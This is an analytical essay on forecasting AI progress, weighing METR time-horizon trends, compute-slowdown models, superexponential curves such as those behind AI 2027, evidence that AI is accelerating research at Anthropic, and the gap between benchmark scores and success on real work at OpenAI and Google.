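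For a while, results at a higher success rate seemed to give the flattening view more support. At 80% success, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* saw stagnation after GPT-4, a burst of growth from reinforcement learning, and a return to the old slope after o3. METR's method partly explains the low figure. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower and lowers the 80% value, and other reasonable curves raise it by up to 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about an hour at 80% success. Even if the reader was right, the old slope was a doubling every seven months, so the pattern suggests slower exponential growth rather than a ceiling.

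### A product of S-curves

The elaborate model, with its two S-curves, is harder to refute than the single one, because it follows METR's exponential until the middle of 2026. Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of it. Suppose overall ability is the product of $k$ components, each following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and their inflection points come at equal intervals $\alpha$:

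$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Long before its inflection point, each component grows like $e^x$, so the product of all $k$ grows like $e^{kx}$. Once the first component has levelled off, the product grows roughly like $e^{(k-1)x}$. The other components level off in turn, and after the last one passes its inflection point, the product can at most quadruple. Until then ability keeps multiplying, and someone who looks only at the total may not notice that one technology after another has stopped improving.

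In the theorem, growth slows before the plateau. With three components, a doubling time that starts at four months lengthens to six months after the first inflection point and to twelve after the second, so the line on a logarithmic plot would bend downwards well before the end. METR's measurements instead doubled faster after 2024, when base ability was supposed to be levelling off. The fitted model can accommodate this because reasoning starts from nothing in 2024 and may grow at its own pace, whereas in the theorem every component grows at the same rate from the beginning. The theorem proves that a plateau can follow growth that looked exponential, but METR's measurements so far don't show the earlier slowdown it describes.

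The model predicted that reasoning would pass its inflection point in June 2026. Later results don't fit this prediction well. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data ran until the end of October, and according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's benchmark index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae adds METR's caution that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The index also measures something different from time horizons, and four months is a short time to see a curve level off. Still, a slowdown that began in June should have lowered the rate, and there is no sign that it did.

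Only the paper's suggestion that the exponential may depend on new methods arriving in time remains plausible. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with others and found, on three measures of capability, a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast. It can't tell how much of this came from reasoning itself, because within the same few months companies also began to use more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning. A fourth measure, based on a coding test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. Still, the timing fits the idea that a single family of methods produced most of the recent gains.

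Ge and colleagues conclude that a forecaster has to judge whether another advance as big as reasoning is coming, and that this takes knowledge of the field that curve fitting can't supply. Anyone who extends METR's line implicitly assumes that research will keep producing such advances as often as it has, though a straight line on a logarithmic plot doesn't show that assumption. The assumption may be reasonable, since aircraft kept breaking speed records for decades by moving from one kind of engine to the next.

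### Why steady progress takes exponentially growing inputs

The second argument concerns the computing power, or compute, used to train AI models. Each doubling of compute tends to improve a model's ability by a similar amount, whether the starting point is small or large. To improve its models at a steady pace, a company therefore has to double its compute at regular intervals, which means exponential growth in chips, electricity and money.

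Suppose a company instead adds the same amount of compute every year, equal to what it has today. Its first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. Progress continues, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last, even though the company is spending more than ever.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated that a 1% increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. At that rate, doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. The five doublings between Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon and a working month would take about 2,000 times the compute if nothing else improved.

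Better algorithms also get more out of the same compute. Whitfill and colleagues put this gain at about 3.5 times a year, though the estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37 times. If algorithms improved on their own, the trend could continue even if compute stopped growing. The argument for flattening therefore also needs a reason to think that better algorithms depend on more compute.

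### Training compute after 2018

One well-known exponential trend in AI training compute did not last. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold in total, compared with about sevenfold if it had doubled every two years.

Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the compute used in AI experiments was growing so fast that they would soon become unaffordable. A doubling time of 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000 in five years. If the price of a calculation halves every two years, the cost still grows about 36,000-fold, so a company that paid $1 million for a training run in 2018 would have had to pay $36 billion in 2023 to keep up with the trend.

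Companies did not keep up that pace. From 2012 to 2022, training compute doubled about every 5.7 months, and Whitfill and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or doubling every five to six months. Part of the apparent slowdown may come from the choice of endpoints. The 300,000-fold increase comes from comparing two exceptional systems, AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and one very large training run at the end of a short series makes the whole trend look steeper.

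Someone who extended the 2018 trend to 2025 would have predicted about 700 times more compute than growth of 4.5-fold a year would have produced. Compute kept growing exponentially but took longer to double. METR's time-horizon series begins in 2019, after OpenAI published its figure, so the growth in time horizons that people now extrapolate took place largely while compute was growing at the slower pace. The episode supports the claim that cost can break a trend in inputs, but it gives less support to the idea that progress then stops.

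### Time horizons if compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues turned the argument into a model that gives dates. They assume, first, that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. They then assume that algorithms improve because companies run experiments, and that the compute for those experiments is what limits the pace. As ideas get harder to find, experiments need ever more compute to keep algorithms improving at the same rate. Training and algorithms then depend on the same input, and the result is

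$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\frac{d\log C}{dt}$$

Here $Y$ is the time horizon and $C$ is all the compute a company uses for research and training. The number $\gamma$ is the 0.45 from above, $\lambda$ measures how much running more experiments helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Everything before the last term is constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

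Whitfill and colleagues tested whether $\gamma$ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. They inferred most of the models' time horizons from other benchmarks. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, perhaps because they had too little training data for their size, and adjusting for that raised the figure to 95%. The researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

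The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. In those projections, compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. A time horizon of one month at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years because more of the doublings come after the slowdown. If returns to compute also diminish, as results from the largest Llama and Qwen models tentatively suggest, even a one-week time horizon at 50% success is delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main version.

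These delays were measured against a forecast that has since moved earlier. Whitfill and colleagues extended the seven-month trend, which reached one month in 2029, after the slowdown in compute had begun. Malo and colleagues extended the trend since 2023, which reaches one month in September 2027, before the slowdown begins. On that trend, OpenAI's projected slowdown would hardly affect the one-month threshold at 50% success, though it could still delay the working-year threshold by a long time.

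The faster trend also undermines the formula itself, because it implies that the formula's constant nearly doubled in two years. In the data behind the formula, compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, three- to fourfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in compute, and infers that ability depends less on compute than people had believed. METR reached a compatible finding at Anthropic, where it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration.

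But compute could still matter a great deal at the new rate. If horizons now grow tenfold a year when compute grows 3.5-fold, and the two growth rates remain proportional, halving compute's exponential growth rate would bring the doubling time back to about seven months. Progress would be slower but still exponential, and under this formula it would plateau only if compute stopped growing.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, neither human nor AI researchers limit the search for better algorithms, so automating that work can't speed it up. When they added human researchers as a limit, but not AI ones, they found that halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI systems took over much of the research, as those who expect the curve to steepen predict, horizon growth would no longer be proportional to compute growth.

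### Spending on answers, and the limits visible in 2026

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for another reason. *METR Time Horizons* reports his view that recent gains came mainly from inference scaling, which means letting a model use more compute on each task. It adds that if he is right, progress will soon return to its pace before 2024. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expected appreciable slowing from 2027.

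A company pays for training once, but it pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. If each further improvement takes ten times as much computation per task, the cost of running a $1 job rises to $10 and then to $100. At some point it is cheaper to hire a person. Falling computation prices delay that point, but they would prevent it only if they fell as fast as the computation per task rose. Ord's explanation is disputed, and the dispute is hard to settle partly because Epoch AI has had difficulty separating inference from reinforcement learning.

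Spending on training and research compute grows almost as quickly. Suppose compute has to grow 3.5-fold a year while the price of a calculation halves every two years. Spending then has to grow about 2.5-fold a year, and a company that spends $10 billion this year would need more than $900 billion five years later. Few companies could finance that unless their revenue grew nearly as fast. Even a company with the money may have to wait for facilities to be built. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho that lengthening lead times will slow the growth of compute. Larger data centres also need more chips and electricity before they can open.

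There were signs that compute was scarce in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of the year, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought this was unlikely to last because there was not enough compute. A shortage that limits sales does not directly show that research is short of compute. But customers and researchers use many of the same chips, so a company that is short of them has to choose between serving today's models and training the next ones.

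METR's tentative finding that Anthropic faced no major bottleneck covers only the period to autumn 2027. OpenAI projected that compute growth would slow from about 2028, so the curve could flatten soon afterwards even if METR is right about the coming year.

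## The view that the curve will steepen

Forecasters who expect the curve to steepen base their case on a feedback loop that Whitfill and colleagues' compute model leaves out. If each better model helps researchers build the next one sooner, the doubling time should shrink as models improve. The faster it shrinks, the earlier the curve would cross each threshold, but nobody has measured that rate well.

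### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

Suppose a time horizon takes four months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second doubling takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and the tenth about a month and a half. If $T$ is the length of the first doubling and $s$ is the fraction by which each one shortens, the first $n$ doublings take

$$t_n = T \cdot \frac{1-(1-s)^n}{s}$$

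As $n$ grows, $(1-s)^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches $T/s = 4/0.1 = 40$ months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, compared with only ten if the doubling time stayed fixed at four months.

Something would interrupt such a curve before the fortieth month, since no company can run infinitely many experiments. An infinite time horizon could still make sense, because it would mean that a model succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length.

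The date depends heavily on the assumed 10%. The table gives the wait in months when the first doubling takes four.

| Each doubling shorter by | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 40.0 | 80.0 | never |
| 2% | 19.2 | 36.6 | 66.5 | 200 |
| 5% | 18.1 | 32.1 | 51.3 | 80 |
| 10% | 16.4 | 26.1 | 35.1 | 40 |
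| 20% | 13.4 | 17.9 | 19.8 | 20 |

Changing the 10% to 5% moves the last date from 40 months to 80, and changing it to 2% moves it to almost 17 years. Five doublings, roughly the number needed to get from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon to a working month, take 16 to 20 months in every row but the last. Steepening therefore matters much more for forecasting fully automated research than for forecasting a one-month time horizon, where a forecaster can nearly ignore it.

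A year of measurements would do little to show which row is right. The time horizon grows 8-fold in twelve months if the doubling time is fixed, 9-fold if each doubling is 5% shorter, and 10.4-fold if each is 10% shorter. These figures differ by less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to more than twice it.

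### The curve behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast to use such a curve accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. The forecast estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extended METR's time horizons until they were long enough for such work. In a little under half of the simulated futures, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The forecasters reasoned that later doublings might be easier because someone who can finish a one-month project needs few new skills to finish a two-month one. Separately, the simulation also sped up progress as AI began to help with research.

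In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized this model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, arguing that the forecasters had given little justification for the superexponential curve and that it produced early dates almost regardless of how capable models were at the start. In the worked example, suppose a threshold appears to be ten doublings away, but today's time horizon is really a thousand times shorter than measured, which adds ten more. That error delays the crossing by 40 months if the doubling time is fixed, but by only nine on the 10% curve. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the assumed 10%. When titotal extended the curves into the past, they also fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly.

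Lifland accepted several of the corrections and revised the forecast to later dates, but he defended the possibility of superexponential growth. An AI that can do tasks of any length as well as people can has an infinite time horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. So if such an AI is ever to exist, the measured time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show when the curve would steepen or why 10% is the right figure.

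In December 2025 the forecasters' organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced the model. The new one estimates how much each doubling of the time horizon requires in extra computing power or better algorithms, and separately calculates how fast research supplies them. This separates two reasons for steepening that the old curve had partly combined: longer tasks may become relatively easier, and AI may speed up research. The new model predicted fully automated coding about three years later than the old one did, mainly because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point.

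### One change of slope in the public record

Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of eight. The index behaves roughly like the logarithm of a time horizon, so a steady gain in points means exponential growth, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. But the line has stayed nearly straight since it steepened, and with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put the gain since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. If the doubling time had shrunk continuously, the line would have kept getting steeper. Reasoning models or the expansion of reinforcement learning could explain a single change in 2024 without AI systems helping with research.

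The public index omits the models that companies are using internally but have not yet released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers some of these models. Its main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. On AECI, progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, so Anthropic gained about as much in one year as in the previous two. Overall, METR thought capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

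Three of the models behind the estimate finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and adding newer models raised this to 1.9. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concedes that someone who looks only at public models can still see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. That jump was large, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic made half a year's normal progress in two months.

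The ratio also depends on how the scores are analysed. Other reasonable choices gave METR ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR considered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up, since a company that starts behind can adopt methods others have already shown to work and improve faster than the field for a while. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

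If time horizons speed up by the same factor as the index, METR's doubling time of 131 days falls to 94 days with a factor of 1.4, or to 69 days with a factor of 1.9. Counting from Claude Opus 4.5, time horizons would then cross the one-month threshold in March 2027 or November 2026, respectively, instead of September 2027.

Both figures compare average slopes over two periods, so neither shows that the curve is still steepening. If a quantity that had doubled every four months began to steepen smoothly in October 2025 and averaged 1.9 times its old pace over the following year, each doubling would have to take about 28% less time than the last. By October 2026 the quantity would be doubling every 18 days, and it would become infinite in December. Nothing METR has published suggests growth like that, so the year looks more like a sudden rise to a faster pace, perhaps with some milder steepening.

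### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026 to AI, and called the figure very uncertain. It thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Much of its reasoning about AI's share is missing from the public version.

The public evidence about AI's role is harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff mainly use AI as an assistant. In September the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that this means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any part of the research that Anthropic measured. In informal polls, employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they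 would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally.

Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), first author on METR's 2025 paper, calculated that if each line is as good as before, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have at least doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with him. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027.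 METR's own staff, who knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated such gains, gave the lowest answers of any group.

A doubling of overall progress may require a much bigger gain than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling in three steps:

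- Capability grows through both computing power and better algorithms. If algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress and all of the acceleration, they must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty.
- Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up between 4-fold and 9-fold.
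- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary gain may be about 10-fold.

Cotra notes that this agrees with the 12-fold gain employees report. The agreement adds little evidence, because the polls are weak and each step in the calculation depends on an assumption. Before METR's report, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even a 4-fold gain was very unlikely. Todd had also thought that AI's help was probably too small to explain Claude Mythos Preview. In the survey he cites, only one of 18 researchers thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

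Extra computing power for experiments would make the numbers easier to reconcile. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

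If labour and compute rise by the same factor, software progress rises by that factor too. Algorithms can then improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast with only a 2.5- to 3-fold gain in labour, which is much closer to Kwa's estimate and the survey answers. On this account, labour supplies 55% of the software gain, measured in logarithms, which reduces METR's 80% to 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have argued that greater inputs may explain much of the acceleration.

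METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration does not settle this objection, because a company can spend more on experiments without making its training runs grow faster. But Tadepalli's case rests on Anthropic's incentives, and he would need figures for its experiment compute to confirm it. One could also reply that purchases AI made worthwhile are part of AI's contribution. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because a company can copy a helpful model cheaply but must pay for each additional chip, and the limits on inputs fully apply to those chips.

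### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's full report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that removing most of the key evidence makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

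Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors like to hear that a company is improving quickly. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but took no payment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also criticised Anthropic's public risk report of August for understating the acceleration. This makes deliberate exaggeration by METR unlikely. METR could still have misread the evidence in good faith, and it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings. Outsiders can reasonably trust the finding that progress sped up, for which the index gives some public support, more than the 80% figure.

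This uncertainty matters in practice because of Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy's threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet this threshold, while Cotra believes it already has. METR's 95% interval for the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8, so the index alone is not enough to tell whether progress is twice as fast.

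### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Whether it compounds depends on two quantities from Whitfill and colleagues' model, $\lambda$ and $\beta$, if $\lambda$ now measures how much extra research labour helps and $\beta$ still measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI did all the research, so that doubling the quality of algorithms, $A$, also doubled the amount of research labour. With a fixed supply of computing power, algorithms would then improve at a rate

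$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, each doubling is faster than the one before. When $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ by 0.15, as in the worked example, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. When $\beta$ exceeds $\lambda$ by 0.15, each takes 11% longer, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. Two forecasters who disagree only slightly about how quickly ideas get harder to find can therefore disagree about whether progress will speed up or slow down.

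People still do part of the research, so labour grows by less than the formula assumes and the feedback is weaker. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. In September 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's finding two months later is compatible with that judgment, because AI can double the pace of research without making it keep rising. By Cotra's own reasoning, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace, because the easy ideas run out sooner and Anthropic hires people no faster than before.

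## The view that the measured number is not what matters

A forecast of test scores can be accurate without predicting the outcome people care about. If METR's time horizon reaches a working month in 2027, AI companies won't necessarily be able to give their models month-long projects. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* raised the problem in May 2025, when the best models had 50% time horizons of about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people were still writing their own. Epoch AI said people might be underusing AI, but thought the models' limitations were the more basic reason.

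### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

By late 2026 OpenAI and Google had published success rates for the work their own staff give to AI. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these rates to estimate the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which is 33 and 41 times longer. The original AI 2027 scenario had models finishing months-long tasks by this point, which was too high by a factor of more than 100.

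Naam estimated the nine and six hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rather than taking them from METR measurements. He used a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the index doubles the 80% time horizon. The highest measured value on his chart, for Claude Mythos Preview, is four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI was using newer models by October, so the true gap may well be wider than 15-fold, but the 33-fold figure depends on the rule of thumb holding for models that METR had not tested.

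Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upward before comparing it, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. Without that correction, the gap would be even larger.

Google DeepMind published its chart with Gemini 4 Argon. Naam describes it as very similar to OpenAI's, but it covers only one period, so it can't show growth. Anthropic has released nothing as detailed. Any claim about how fast performance on real work is improving therefore depends on OpenAI's data.

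### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, covers January to July. An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had done what researchers asked, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. Unlike METR, OpenAI did not time people doing the same work. It also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so its data probably also lean towards work that is easy to check.

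In these data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The same post announced that OpenAI had an "automated research intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. A company can thus describe its systems as handling minutes or days of work, depending on how much help it allows and how often it expects them to succeed.

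OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November used a revised method to extend the series to October, and reported how often agents finished tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied more by kind of work than between these two task lengths. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Monitoring a run may take a person hours without being difficult. A single task length doesn't show these differences, whether it is measured on a benchmark or on work at OpenAI.

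### A constant gap or a widening one

If real tasks stay 33 times shorter than benchmark estimates, the benchmark trend is still useful for forecasting. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling, so a forecaster can simply add 20 months to the date the benchmark implies for each threshold. Even the 100-fold error in AI 2027 would add only about 27 months.

If the gap between the benchmark and real work is widening, the time horizon doubles more slowly on real work, and a fixed correction won't be enough. The table shows the wait for an 80% time horizon, in months from October 2026. The benchmark estimate starts at 8.8 hours, which is 33 times the 16-minute starting point for real tasks.

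| Threshold | Benchmark, doubling every 4 months | Real tasks, doubling every 4 months | Real tasks, doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | already crossed | 20 | 39 |
| 40 hours | 9 | 29 | 58 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17 | 37 | 74 |

With a constant gap, models would complete month-long tasks at OpenAI late in 2029. With a doubling time of eight months, they would do so at the end of 2032.

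Naam argues that the gap is widening. He reports that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend implied. But four months is very little time in which to detect a widening gap. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November update, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has been rising by 16.4 points a year. By the five-point rule, the 80% time horizon should then have doubled just once between June and October, so the argument depends on whether one noisy estimate doubled.

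OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check over seven months. Drawing METR's curve through the two groups of tasks, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their typical lengths, gives these time horizons.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% time horizon for tasks at OpenAI grew nearly as fast as METR's trend since 2023, which doubles every 4.3 months. The 80% time horizon hardly grew, which agrees with Naam. But the 80% figures are much less certain, because neither group of tasks had a success rate near 80%, so the curve has to extend far beyond the data. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% time horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time under eight months, while the 50% time horizon would barely change.

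OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Its September data showed notable growth in monitoring and technical help, which agents do well, and more of that work could raise the average even if the models did not improve. Changes in delegation could also bias the average downward, since researchers who come to trust an agent may give it harder problems of the same length.

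The evidence that the gap is large is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is widening. OpenAI's figures fit a roughly constant gap at 50% success and suggest a widening one at 80%, but they cover only seven months at one company, so a forecaster should keep both possibilities open.

An 80% time horizon of 16 minutes also may not be the right number to forecast. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. An agent that fails at most long tasks can still be worth using if a researcher can easily spot the failures. That is not always possible. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable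 effort to correct. Someone forecasting the pace of research would have to know how much effort it takes to check the agents' work, as well as the length of the tasks.

### Why an hour on the benchmark is easier than an hour at work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR times people who get the same instructions as the models and usually know nothing else about the task. It therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often finish much faster.

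Naam cites an estimate that this difference in familiarity could be as much as tenfold. If OpenAI's estimates assume a person who knows the work, a job that counts as ten hours on METR's scale might count as one hour on OpenAI's. A tenfold difference would account for about two-thirds of the doublings in the 33-fold gap, and that part of the gap would reflect only a difference in units. The remaining factor of 3.3 would delay a crossing by about seven months.

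Some of that remainder probably comes from what METR calls messiness, the features of real work that its tasks lack. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an early critique of METR's 2025 paper, cites the messiness scores METR gave its longer tasks. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

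Models did worse on METR's messier tasks, but they improved at a fairly similar rate on messy and clean ones. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Both findings support a constant gap, but they don't establish one for research, because no task in the 2025 suite was as messy as writing a research paper.

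The gap could also plausibly widen, with benchmark scores rising faster than performance at work. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and a benchmark needs the same kind of program to score its tasks. Companies can therefore train their models on tasks much like METR's, but they can't easily train them to choose a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

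METR tried to measure some of this less checkable work in an update published within a day of Naam's post. Its staff found the models' evaluation designs useless, and Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". METR's results show that models are weaker where success depends on judgment. Repeating the tests on later models would show whether they are catching up.

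### Where METR's scale runs out

METR's estimates also become less reliable as models improve, even on well-specified software tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Lee explains that strong models get wider confidence intervals on METR's test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, rather than all scoring just below 100% as they would on an ordinary test.

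Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress if each doubling takes four months. When METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, METR researcher Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

*How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism of the original suite. It reproduces METR's exponential trend from each model's overall success rate and the spread of task lengths, without using data on which tasks the model completed. A time horizon is in this sense a percentage score converted into hours, and the conversion depends on which tasks METR has collected. According to the post, only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models, and those tasks were in areas that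 AI companies train for.

Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for such work, since many would have to leave their jobs to do it.

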